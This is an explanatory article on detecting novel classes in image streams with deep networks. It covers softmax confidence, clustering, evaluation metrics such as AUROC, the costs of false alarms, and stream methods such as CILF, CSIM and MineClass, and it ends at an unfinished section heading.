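# Detecting novel classes in image streams with deep networks

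## Image classifiers, embeddings and data streams

In machine learning, an image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. Novel class detection is the problem of identifying images that belong to none of them. The classifier is usually a neural network trained on labelled pictures of, say, cats, dogs and frogs, which are its known classes. If pictures of trucks then start to arrive, trucks are a novel class, because the network has not yet had any labelled images of them. A useful system would set the truck pictures aside, get their true label from a person, and add trucks to the list.

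*Classification under Streaming Emerging New Classes* (2016) divides the task into three parts: detecting the emerging class, classifying the known classes accurately, and updating the model efficiently. It handles all three with an ensemble of random decision trees. For images, researchers mostly use deep networks, because raw pixels don't reliably indicate what a picture shows.

### From pixels to probabilities

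A computer represents a colour image as an array of whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A 32 × 32 pixel image is therefore 3,072 numbers. The Stanford CS231n lecture slides *Image Classification* (2025) list the difficulties this causes. For instance, all the pixels change when the camera moves, so the arrays for two photographs of the same cat may have little in common.

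A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each convolutional layer slides small filters, which are grids of learned weights, often 3 by 3, across the whole image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The next layer does the same to the results, so later layers can detect larger patterns than single edges. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) describes a small network of this kind. Its 13 convolutional layers, two of which halve the width and height, turn a 32 × 32 × 3 image into an 8 × 8 grid with 64 numbers at each position. The network then averages over the positions to produce a single list of 64 numbers.

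That list is the embedding, the vector that represents an image in the network before the network assigns it a class. One last layer turns the 64 numbers into 10, one per class. That layer has only 640 of the network's 174,128 weights, so nearly everything the network has learned is in the layers that produce the embedding.

The raw number for each class is its logit. In ResNet-18, a larger network whose embedding has 512 numbers, the last layer computes the logits as W·F(x) + b, as *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) writes it. Here F(x) is the embedding of image x, W holds one row of 512 weights for each class, and b holds one constant for each class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. To get probabilities the network applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

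p(class c) = exp(logit of c) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and frog are 4, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63. Dividing each by 63 gives about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which sum to 1 before rounding. Cat has the highest value, so the network predicts "cat".

When the same network receives a picture of a truck, it still computes only three logits, so the truck also gets three probabilities that sum to one, and one of them has to be the largest. The division in the softmax also removes the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 10 from every logit shrinks each exponential by the same factor, which cancels, so logits of −6, −8 and −10 give the same 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 as before. A truck might well match all three classes badly and get three low logits, but the softmax output would not show that they were low.

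The training loss does not constrain where the network places the embedding of a truck, or of any other image from an unlisted class, because it is computed only on images from the listed classes. For each labelled image, the usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. In an example from Stanford CS231n, a picture of a cat gets a logit of 3.2 for "cat" and 5.1 for one of the wrong classes. Softmax converts the 3.2 to a probability of 0.13, which gives a loss of 2.04. Training adjusts all the weights, including those that produce the embedding, to reduce the average loss over the labelled images.

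Still, most detectors use the embedding. We can measure how far apart two images are in it by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their two lists of numbers. Ideally, images of the same class lie close together and images of different classes lie far apart. Gao, Wang and Chandra (2018), in *Adaptive Image Stream Classification via Convolutional Neural Network with Intrinsic Similarity Metrics*, call these two properties cohesion and separation, and point out that raw images often lack them. For example, a handwritten 1 can look much like a 7. They therefore explicitly train their network to learn an embedding with both properties. A related approach gives each class a prototype, a point in the embedding that represents it, and trains the network to place images near the prototype of their class.

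### Streams, windows and the update cycle

A stream is a sequence of images that arrive over time and that the system cannot store in full. Many methods split it into batches called windows and process one at each time step. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2020) use this setup in *Learning Adaptive Embedding Considering Incremental Class* for their method CILF (Class-Incremental Learning without Forgetting). At time step t, the system has the network from the previous step, a limited memory of labelled images from the known classes, and a new window of unlabelled images, which may contain one novel class, several, or none.

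The system then goes through a cycle:

- It classifies the images in the window that seem to belong to known classes.
- It flags the rest as possibly novel.
- It sends label queries, asking a person for the true class of some or all of the flagged images.
- It updates the network on the newly labelled images together with the stored ones. Without the stored ones the network would tend to lose accuracy on its earlier classes, a problem called forgetting.

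After the update the novel class counts as known, and the next window arrives.

Researchers simulate most of the streams in these experiments from fixed datasets. In one of Yang and colleagues' streams, the network starts with five randomly chosen classes from a ten-class dataset, and one new class appears in each of five windows. In a harder version, it starts with three classes, and two, three and two new ones appear in successive windows. Known classes may also disappear during the stream.

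CSIM, a system by Gao and colleagues, takes images one at a time and puts suspicious ones in a buffer. When the buffer holds 1,000 images, the system groups them into clusters, asks for the true label of one random image per cluster, and copies that label to the whole cluster. It retrains once a newly found class has more than 100 stored images. Labelling one image per cluster saves labour, but if a cluster mixes cats with trucks, some copied labels will be wrong.

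The source and number of labels matter as much as the detector. *Classification under Streaming Emerging New Classes* assumes that true labels exist only for the initial training set, though its method can use later labels if they are available. Yang and colleagues considered letting the network label the flagged images, but chose to rely on people because the network's mistakes would accumulate. In the streams where 30% of the classes were known at the start, training and updating CSIM used the true labels of about 17% of the images for handwritten digits and about 40% for small photographs, which the researchers had converted from colour to grey.

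### Grouping images with k-means

Flagged images have no labels and may come from several novel classes. Many methods therefore need to sort them into groups, and the standard way is k-means clustering. We choose a number of groups, k, and place k centres, often at random. Then we assign each point to its nearest centre, move each centre to the mean of its assigned points, and repeat these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

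In a simple example, four points lie on a line at 1, 2, 9 and 10, with k = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, only the point at 1 goes to the first centre. The other three go to the second, which moves to their mean, 7. In the second round, the point at 2 is closer to 1 than to 7, so it is reassigned to the first centre. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and nothing changes after that.

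With images, the points are embeddings, and k-means works the same way in 512 dimensions as in one. Its known weaknesses also remain. Someone has to choose k, the number of clusters, which in a stream requires knowing how many novel classes have arrived. Poorly chosen starting centres can produce a poor grouping. K-means also assigns every point to a cluster, however far the point lies from all the centres. Earlier stream detectors used that distance to find novel classes. According to Gao and colleagues, they ran k-means on the known images, treated anything outside the resulting clusters as an outlier, and reported a novel class where outliers lay densely together. CSIM groups its flagged images with DBSCAN instead, partly because k-means constrains the shape of a cluster more.

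### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Three datasets recur in this research. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, each 28 × 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) traced the digits to their writers, who were US Census Bureau employees and high school students. MNIST is now an easy dataset. In the paper's experiments, a small convolutional network of a 1990s design misclassified about 0.8% of the test digits.

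CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, 6,000 for each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the 100 classes fall into 20 superclasses of five, such as bicycle, bus, motorcycle, pickup truck and train. A class that an experimenter holds back as novel therefore usually closely resembles some of the known ones.

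In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the ResNet family, a 20-layer network misclassified 8.75% of the CIFAR-10 test images and a 56-layer network misclassified 6.97%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained the same type of network on each CIFAR dataset and got error rates of about 5% on CIFAR-10 and 21% on CIFAR-100. These figures are for ordinary classification, where every test image belongs to a class the network was trained on.

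### Measuring a detector

Most detectors compute a novelty score for each image, which is higher when the image looks less like the known classes, and flag every image whose score exceeds a threshold. The miss rate is the share of novel images that the detector fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of images from known classes that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

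If a window contains 100 images, 10 of them trucks (novel) and 90 of known classes, and the detector flags 8 of the trucks and 9 of the known images, its miss rate is 2 in 10, or 20%, and its false-alarm rate is 9 in 90, or 10%. Recall is the share of novel images that the detector flags, here 0.8, and equals one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged images that are novel, here 8 of 17, or 0.47. The F-measure combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.59, and is high only when both are high.

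With many classes, the macro F-measure averages the scores of the individual classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The micro F-measure pools the counts of all classes and computes one score from them.

Accuracy is misleading here. The detector above is right about 89 of the 100 images, but a detector that never flags anything would be right about 90. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead of relying on accuracy. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, because the curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from its strictest setting to its loosest.

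The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen known one. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a short proof. If two novel images have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three known images have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one novel and one known image. The novel image has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair.

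Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every novel image above every known one give 1. A value below 0.5 means that known images tend to score higher than novel ones. Howard (2026) notes in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* that such scores can still separate the two groups well; a detector with an AUROC of 0 would be perfect if its sign were reversed. A published AUROC far below 0.5 therefore needs an explanation, since reversing the sign would have improved it.

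AUROC needs at least one novel and one known image, and *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) notes that otherwise the estimate becomes zero divided by zero. AUROC is therefore undefined for a stream window without novel classes, and anyone who averages over windows has to decide how to handle such windows.

The other limit is that the AUROC ignores how rare novel images are. If the miss rate stays at 20% and the false-alarm rate at 10%, but only 10 images in 10,000 are trucks, the detector catches 8 of the trucks and also flags 999 known images. Precision falls from 0.47 to below 0.01, and the person who answers the label queries looks at about 126 images for every truck found.

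## Why a classifier should flag classes it was never taught

The case for flagging rests on four premises:

1. New classes will appear after training.
2. A closed-set network, whose only outputs are its known classes, must give every image one of those names.
3. The network's confidence, which is the softmax probability of the class it picks, does not reliably fall on unfamiliar images.
4. A wrong name costs more than a flag.

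If all four premises are true, a system without a detector will keep giving old names to new things, often with no sign of error, and these mistakes will do more harm than asking a person would have. In that case, the system should flag new classes. But some of the premises are much more secure than others, and none of them covers how many false alarms a detector raises.

### Do new classes appear?

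Yang and colleagues motivate CILF with driverless cars that encounter unknown objects, face recognition systems that encounter strangers, and image search engines that receive new categories. These examples are plausible, but they aren't evidence that new classes appear in practice. Experiments on methods like CILF can't provide that evidence either, because the experimenter decides when to introduce each new class. The need to handle new classes also isn't universal. There are only ten digits, so a program that reads them may never need another class, though someone might still give it a letter.

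*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses 14,427 dermatology cases, each with up to six photographs, from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Only 26 conditions had at least 100 cases, the researchers' minimum for treating a condition as its own class. The other 199 conditions, some with a single case, were each too rare to train on, but together they account for 3,130 cases, or about 22% of the total.

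Dermatologists have names for all 199 rare conditions, but 65 of them were new to the network because the researchers kept them out of training and validation and used them only for the final test. The study supports a modest version of the premise, that a list of classes with enough training data will leave out some that do turn up. It doesn't show new classes arising while a system is in use, because the researchers worked from stored cases.

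Broad pretraining might weaken the premise, because developers often start from a network already trained on a huge image collection. Few everyday objects are then wholly unfamiliar to the network, even if its final list of classes omits them, though whether such classes still count as novel is partly a matter of definition. Guha Roy and colleagues compared several starting points for separating rare from common skin conditions. With the same training method afterwards, a network pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, reached an AUROC of 0.770. Pretraining on JFT, a much larger collection, gave 0.794. The better of two methods for further pretraining on unlabelled skin photographs, using more than 271,000 extra images, gave 0.788.

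Broader pretraining helped, but even the best of these networks put about one pair in five in the wrong order. I doubt a 2021 experiment settles how much of the problem remains with today's larger models. Pretraining also doesn't change the final list of classes.

### A name from the list, whatever the image

The second premise is true by construction for an ordinary softmax classifier, as in the truck example, where the three probabilities summed to one. Chambers, Gaber and Abdallah (2020) make the same point about most deep networks in their paper on *DeepStreamCE*, a method that looks for new classes in a network's internal activations. They worry most about safety-critical streams, such as those in autonomous vehicles, flight control and medical imaging, where someone has to catch a wrong classification quickly.

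The obvious solution is to add an output for "none of these". Guha Roy and colleagues trained a network on the 26 common conditions plus 1,111 cases of 68 rare ones, with a single extra class for all the rare cases, and tested it on 65 other rare conditions they had held back. The AUROC was 0.756, against 0.721 for a network that had no extra class and relied on its confidence alone. It rose to the 0.794 above when they gave each of the 68 conditions its own output, added up their probabilities, and also trained the network to distinguish common conditions from rare ones.

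An extra output can therefore avoid the second premise, but someone has to collect examples of "other" in advance, and the next new class may look more like a known class than like any of those examples.

### Confidence on unfamiliar images

A forced choice is harmful because the network's confidence can stay high when the image is unfamiliar, so users can't reliably avoid wrong names by ignoring those with a low probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network on the MNIST digits and then fed it images of Gaussian noise, in which every pixel is a random number drawn from a bell curve. The network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. The average was 92% for pictures of typeface characters and 86% for real digits that the network misclassified. These probabilities are high partly because the exponential in the softmax turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead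 in probability.

In the same experiment, confidence separated the noise from the real digits with an AUROC of 0.90. This was possible because most real digits scored even higher than the noise's average confidence of 91%. A user who read 91% as "nearly certain" would be badly misled, but a detector with a well-chosen threshold could still catch much of the noise, which is why researchers still use confidence as a baseline detector.

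The 91% is also specific to that network and that kind of noise. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits. Its average confidence was only 46% on noise smoothed with a filter, but 82% on handwritten letters, which look far more like digits.

Noise isn't a novel class, so the results on real photographs matter more here. A ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10, and its average confidence was measured on several kinds of image. The AUROC shows how well confidence separated each kind from the CIFAR-10 test images.

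| Images given to the CIFAR-10 network | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images (known classes) | 0.95 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Average confidence falls from 0.95 on familiar photographs to about 0.75 or 0.80 on unfamiliar ones, but not reliably. The AUROC is 0.86, which means that when a familiar image is paired with an unfamiliar one, the unfamiliar image gets the higher confidence about one time in seven. The network trained on CIFAR-100 did worse, with an AUROC of 0.72. Its average confidence was 0.75 on its own test images and 0.56 on CIFAR-10 images.

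The AUROC in the last row of the table is far below 0.5 because nearly all the altered noise images received higher confidence than the real photographs. Hein and colleagues had searched around each noise image for the version that gave the highest confidence, changing each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A natural stream is unlikely to contain such images, but they show that a classifier can be highly confident about an image that doesn't resemble any known class.

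### Why confidence can grow with distance

Hein and colleagues also proved that this isn't an accident of training for a large family of networks, those that use the ReLU function or close variants of it. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The theorem also covers convolutional networks and ResNets.

Multiplying any input x by a growing number α moves it away from zero along a straight line. The proof tracks how the logits change along this line.

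As long as no ReLU in the network switches between zero and positive, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The switching points divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and a single set of weights and constants applies within each. Each region is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. An input moving in a straight line therefore can't return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

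From then on, the logit of class k is

logit of k at αx = α · s(k) + a(k)

where s(k) is the weighted sum of the values in x, using the weights for class k in that last region, and a(k) is the constant. The gap between the logits of classes k and j is α · (s(k) − s(j)) + a(k) − a(j). If k is the class with the largest s, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, while the constants stay where they are. Softmax probabilities depend only on these gaps, so the probability of class k approaches 1.

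Suppose that s is 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog, and that the constants are zero. Increasing α then raises the probability of "cat" without making the input any more cat-like. The probability is 0.67 at α = 1. At α = 5 the logits are 15, 10 and 5, and the probability is 0.993. At α = 10 it is 0.99995.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in a region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition. The result then holds for almost every x. The exceptions are inputs for which two classes tie for the largest s.

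Softmax alone doesn't cause high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove the opposite result for radial basis function networks, an older design whose logits are sums of terms that shrink as the input moves away from the training examples. Far from all these examples, every logit is close to zero, so each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K. With ten classes, each gets about 10%, which is what we'd want from a classifier with no relevant data.

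How much does this matter for images? Pixel values have a maximum, so α can't grow forever, and the authors themselves point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply. They therefore tested it. Starting from images of random noise, they looked for the smallest α at which the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, and the median was 8.1. Most of the scaled values were then too large for a valid image. But when they cut these back to the allowed maximum, the network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the images. (The MNIST network in Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise experiment used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it.)

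I think a bigger reservation is that most novel classes aren't far from the training data in this sense. A photograph of a truck has ordinary pixel values. To reduce confidence far from the data, Hein and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 network on noise as well as photographs. They searched around each noise image for the version with the highest confidence and trained the network to spread its probability evenly there. Average confidence on the adjusted noise fell from 1.00 to 0.11, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the training didn't help with unfamiliar objects closer to the data, as average confidence on CIFAR-100 images stayed at 0.76 and the AUROC stayed at about 0.85.

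So the third premise holds, but its main support is the measurements on photographs. The theorem gives a reason not to expect a ReLU network's confidence to drop merely because an input is strange.

### What a wrong name costs

Guha Roy and colleagues quantify the fourth premise by assigning penalties to errors. Naming the wrong condition has a penalty of 1, whether the true condition is rare or common. Flagging a common condition has a penalty of 0.5, because the user can still seek further advice. Correct names and flags have no penalty.

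These penalties imply a rule for when to flag. Let p be the chance that a case is a rare condition, and suppose for now that the network never confuses two common conditions. Naming the case then carries an average penalty of p and flagging it carries 0.5 × (1 − p), so flagging is better when p is above 1/3. In practice, the best system in the study, an average of five networks, named only 76% of the common test cases correctly. Accounting for those errors lowers the threshold to about 0.21.

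A dermatologist checked the penalties used in the scoring, but the researchers describe them as approximations and didn't measure harm to patients. The scoring also treats all rare conditions alike. Of the 937 rare test cases, 577 had conditions that dermatologists rated as low risk, with at most temporary discomfort if untreated, and 64 had conditions that could cause permanent impairment or death. A two-to-one ratio is probably too high for some of the low-risk conditions and far too low for the severe ones.

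The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Highway Accident Report* describes a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018. A test car under the control of Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

According to the NTSB, the system detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before the impact and labelled her first as a vehicle, then as "other". It switched between those two labels several times, then went to "bicycle", "other" and "bicycle" again, without ever labelling her as a pedestrian.

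The system had labels for pedestrians and for bicyclists, so it misclassified a slightly unusual example of a class it knew, not a novel class. It also had a label for unknown objects, "other", so it wasn't strictly closed-set. The trouble was that it assumed an "other" object would stay where it was, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It also discarded the record of the object's earlier positions every time the label changed, so it couldn't work out where the woman was heading.

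The system identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The human operator was supposed to step in, but she was looking down until about a second before the crash.

The NTSB's analysis concentrated on Uber's safety culture, including its poor oversight of operators, and on the lack of safety requirements for testing on public roads. I think the Tempe crash is evidence that a flag is only as useful as the response to it, and that people who fear false alarms will weaken that response. It would be wrong to claim that a novelty detector would have prevented the death. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could no longer avoid a collision.

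### When false alarms outnumber the finds

Uber's concern about false alarms applies generally and is the most serious objection to flagging. Suppose a stream contains 10,000 images, 100 of them novel, and the detector has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the novel images and 495 of the 9,900 known ones. Only 90 of the 585 images that reach the reviewers are novel, a precision of about 15%.

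With the penalties from the dermatology study, 1 for a wrong name and 0.5 for a needless flag, this detector would be worse than none. If the network names all the known images correctly and flags nothing, the 100 novel images get wrong names, for a total penalty of 100. With the detector, the ten misses add 10 and the 495 needless flags add 247.5, for a total of 257.5. Flagging helps here only if a wrong name is more than 5.5 times as bad as a needless flag (495 needless flags divided by 90 novel images caught). That is presumably true for a dangerous skin condition, but I doubt it is for a holiday photo.

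The fourth premise therefore needs to be stronger. The wrong names that the detector prevents must together do more harm than all the needless flags it raises, and this can be false even if one wrong name does more harm than one flag.

The detector saves reviewers work. They would have to look at 100 images for every novel one if they picked at random, but only 6.5 with the detector. Some false alarms would also be useful, because they would fall on images of known classes that the network was about to misclassify. And if the aim is to learn the new class, reviewers don't need every example of it, so the system can use a stricter threshold and accept more misses. But for half the flags to be correct while the detector still finds 90 novel images, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

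The precision of the flags depends heavily on how rare novel images are. If 20% of the images were novel, roughly the share of rare conditions in the skin cases, the same error rates would produce 1,800 correct flags and 400 false ones, a precision of 82%. Guha Roy and colleagues found the lowest total cost at a threshold that caught 92% of the rare cases. However, rare conditions made up 44% of their test cases, about twice their share of the full dataset, so a clinic would probably want to flag less readily.

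A detector that catches 90% of novel images and wrongly flags 5% of known ones must have an AUROC of at least 0.855. If we pair each novel image with each known one, the novel image is above the threshold and the known image is not in 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of the pairs. The best system in the dermatology study reached only 0.83, so it would have higher error rates than this detector.

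## What counts as a novel class

The definition of a novel class determines whether flagging an image is a correct detection or a false alarm. It has to specify the network and the time as well as the class, because a class such as trucks stops being novel once the network has trained on labelled pictures of it.

### The definitions in CSIM and CILF

Gao and colleagues define a novel class at time t as a label whose images have never appeared in the stream before t. CSIM starts with a training set whose labels come from the list {1, …, c}. It then receives a stream whose labels come from a longer list, {1, …, c′}, and has to decide for each image whether its class is known or novel. The training set does not indicate how long the second list is.

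Yang and colleagues define the known classes window by window. If Known(t − 1) is the set of classes known before window t, and New(t) is the set of classes that appear for the first time in that window, then

Known(t) = Known(t − 1) ∪ New(t)

Suppose CILF starts with cats, dogs and frogs, and the first window contains cats, dogs, trucks and ships. New(1) is then {truck, ship}, and Known(1) has five classes, including frogs, although the window contained no frogs.

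Taken literally, both definitions stop treating a class as novel too early. Under CSIM's wording, trucks stop being novel once a single truck has appeared, though the network still can't classify the second one. CILF's formula adds ships to the known classes even if the detector missed every ship and nobody labelled any. Novelty should depend on whether the network has trained on the class. *Integrating Novel Class Detection with Classification for Concept-Drifting Data Streams* (Masud, Gao and colleagues, 2009) bases its definition on this. Its system, MineClass, is an ensemble of classifiers, and a class is "existing" if at least one of them has trained on it, and novel otherwise.

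A novel class is one that appears in the stream before the network has received any labelled images of it. This definition leaves the choice of classes to whoever writes the labels.

### Outliers, corrupted images, drift and returning classes

An unusual image may still belong to a known class. The survey *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) gives an example in which horses are the known class. An improbable horse is an outlier, while a zebra is an anomaly because it isn't a horse. By definition, a single truck is enough to make trucks a novel class, but a detector usually needs to see more of them, because it often can't tell from one image whether it shows an odd example of a known class or the first example of a new one.

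*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs look different, from semantic shift, in which the classes are different. A detector may well flag a blurred photograph of a cat, and the user may find that useful, but for novel class detection the flag is a false alarm because the photograph still shows a cat.

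Concept drift is a change over time in the data that a classifier receives. For example, a known class can change in appearance, as cars have over the decades. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026) distinguishes a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each label for a given input, from a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, which may not yet harm the classifier. A new class also changes the mix of inputs, so the paper treats it as a special case of drift.

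After drift, the network should learn that a known class such as cats can look different, whereas a novel class needs a new name. Komorniczak's system uses two autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar input. The system retrains one autoencoder whenever it detects drift. It retrains the other only when someone confirms that a new class has arrived, so that routine retraining doesn't make the new class look familiar. She tested the system on 1,950 synthetic streams of tabular data, not on images.

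A class can also disappear and come back. A road camera might record snowploughs in January and then none until December. In CILF's formula they stay known, because the set of known classes only grows. MineClass, however, discards its oldest classifier if that classifier is the only one trained on a certain class, and then detects that class as novel when it returns. Strictly speaking, the snowploughs aren't novel in December, because someone has already labelled them for the system, so if it can't name them, it has forgotten them.

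### Detection, discovery and the abbreviation NCD

Yang and colleagues use NCD to mean novel class detection, but the survey *Novel Class Discovery* (2023) uses it to mean novel class discovery, a different task.

| Task | What the system is given | What it must output |
|---|---|---|
| Open-set recognition | Labelled images of known classes, then test images | The class of each known image, and "unknown" for the others |
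| Out-of-distribution detection | Labelled training images, sometimes with examples of unfamiliar ones | A flag for each input from a different distribution, often with class names for the rest |
| Novel class detection in a stream | Labelled images of known classes, then unlabelled images over time | The class of each known image and a flag for each novel one, for use in the next update |
| Novel class discovery | Labelled images of known classes, plus unlabelled images that all belong to novel classes | A grouping of the unlabelled images into classes |
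| Generalized category discovery | The same, but with known and novel classes mixed in the unlabelled images | Known classes and new groups |

If a window contains 90 images from known classes, 6 trucks and 4 ships, a detector only has to flag the ten trucks and ships. A discovery method starts with a collection like those ten and has to sort it into trucks and ships. *Learn to Categorize or Categorize to Learn* (2023) points out that open-set recognition discards all the new classes, while novel class discovery assumes that the test data contains nothing else. Streams usually contain known classes too.

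*Generalized Category Discovery* (2022) addresses the mixed case, but not the full stream problem. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) notes that a system can name images of known classes and group the rest in a single batch, whereas open-world learning requires it to keep adding classes over many rounds. More recent variants are closer to the stream problem. *Category Discovery* (2025) lists "continual" discovery, which keeps finding new classes over time, and "on-the-fly" discovery, which must identify them instantly. CILF combines the two tasks by grouping the images it flags, in case several novel classes arrive together.

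Researchers disagree about how open-set recognition differs from out-of-distribution detection. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), open-set recognition concerns new classes from the same domain, while out-of-distribution detection covers any foreign input. If a network were trained on CIFAR-10 without its truck class, pictures of trucks would test open-set recognition, and pictures of house numbers would test out-of-distribution detection. But *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats them as the same task when there are many known classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) puts both into one framework with anomaly, novelty and outlier detection, and attributes some of the confusion to the fields having developed in isolation.

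The training data differ too. *Novel Class Discovery* reports that out-of-distribution detectors generally receive some unfamiliar samples during training, but the formal problem in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) allows none. The task's name is therefore a poor guide to whether two published results are comparable, and it is safer to check which unfamiliar images each detector was trained and tested on.

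### From outliers to a declared class

Researchers worked on detecting novel classes in data streams before deep networks became the usual tool for images. OLINDDA, an early clustering method, treated all known data as one "normal" class. MineClass allowed many known classes and assumed that examples of each class lie close together (cohesion) and far from examples of other classes (separation).

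Under the separation assumption, an example far from all the known data may belong to a new class. If a group of such examples lie close to each other, the cohesion assumption makes it unlikely that they are just noise.

The same team's next system was ECSMiner, which they described in a draft, Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009), *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*, and published in a journal in 2011. It works as follows:

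1. **Summarise the known data.** The system trains one classifier on each labelled chunk of the stream and groups the chunk's examples by clustering. For each cluster it keeps a short summary, including the centre, the radius and the number of examples, and discards the examples themselves. Each cluster covers a sphere, and the spheres together mark the region of the known classes.
2. **Collect outliers.** If a new example lies inside a sphere of at least one classifier in the ensemble, the ensemble votes on its class immediately. If it lies outside all the spheres of every classifier, it goes into a buffer.
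3. **Clean the buffer.** The system removes any example that has waited longer than the length of a chunk, that an updated ensemble now covers, or that turns out to have the label of a known class.
4. **Compare distances.** For an outlier x, let a be the mean distance to its q nearest neighbours among the outliers, and b the mean distance to its q nearest neighbours in the closest known class. The score is q-NSC(x) = (b − a) / max(a, b), which lies between −1 and 1. To save time, the system computes it for small clusters of outliers instead of single ones.
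5. **Vote.** Each classifier votes for a novel class if the clusters with a positive score contain more than q outliers in total. ECSMiner declares a novel class if all the classifiers vote for it. MineClass needed only a majority.

If truck images lie 2 units from each other and 8 from the nearest known class, their score is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. A cat image that lies 3 units from the known cat class and 6 from the nearest other outliers scores (3 − 6)/6 = −0.5. It stays in the buffer but doesn't count towards a new class.

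Masud and colleagues tested MineClass on tables of network connections and forest data. With decision trees as classifiers, it missed 0.7% of the novel examples in the network data and 9.8% in the forest data. A version of OLINDDA with one model per known class missed 26.7% and 18.5%. This comparison probably overstates MineClass's advantage, since OLINDDA assumes a single normal class and the researchers had to adapt it.

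The method also needs enough examples of the new class. In these experiments the minimum was 50 and a chunk held 4,000 examples, so the method would have missed a class that made up 1% of a chunk. If several new classes arrive together, MineClass and ECSMiner report them all as "novel" until the labels arrive.

Drift is a more fundamental problem. If a road camera switches to night mode, its images of cars may all shift into a new, compact region of the feature space. If no classifier in the ensemble has trained on night images, these images lie outside every sphere and close to each other, so ECSMiner would declare a novel class. The q-NSC score measures whether there is a new cluster, which isn't always a new class. Masud and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that without labels a system could mistake two clusters of one class for two classes, or several new classes for one.

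In *Streaming Classification with Emerging New Class by Class Matrix Sketching* (2017), Mu, Zhu and colleagues looked for a test that needs less computation than measuring many distances. Their method, SENC-MaS, compresses the training data D, a matrix with one row per example, into a much smaller matrix G, chosen so that GᵀG ≈ DᵀD. It scores a new example by its largest inner product (the sum of entry-by-entry products) with any row of G. A low score suggests a new class. The threshold is the average score of the training examples, so many examples of known classes will also fall below it and enter the buffer.

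When the buffer is full, SENC-MaS sorts its examples by score, splits them where the two parts have the most similar standard deviations, and treats the lower-scoring part as new. This rule finds a split in any buffer, even one without a new class. The update then relies on true labels for everything in the buffer, which would expose a false split. SENC-MaS thus depends on a form of separation but does not explicitly test for cohesion. Mu and colleagues also suggest keeping the buffer's known examples and checking them for drift, one class at a time.

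Neither assumption is safe on raw pixels, and the older methods did poorly on photographs in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### Why detection needs an assumption about the unknown

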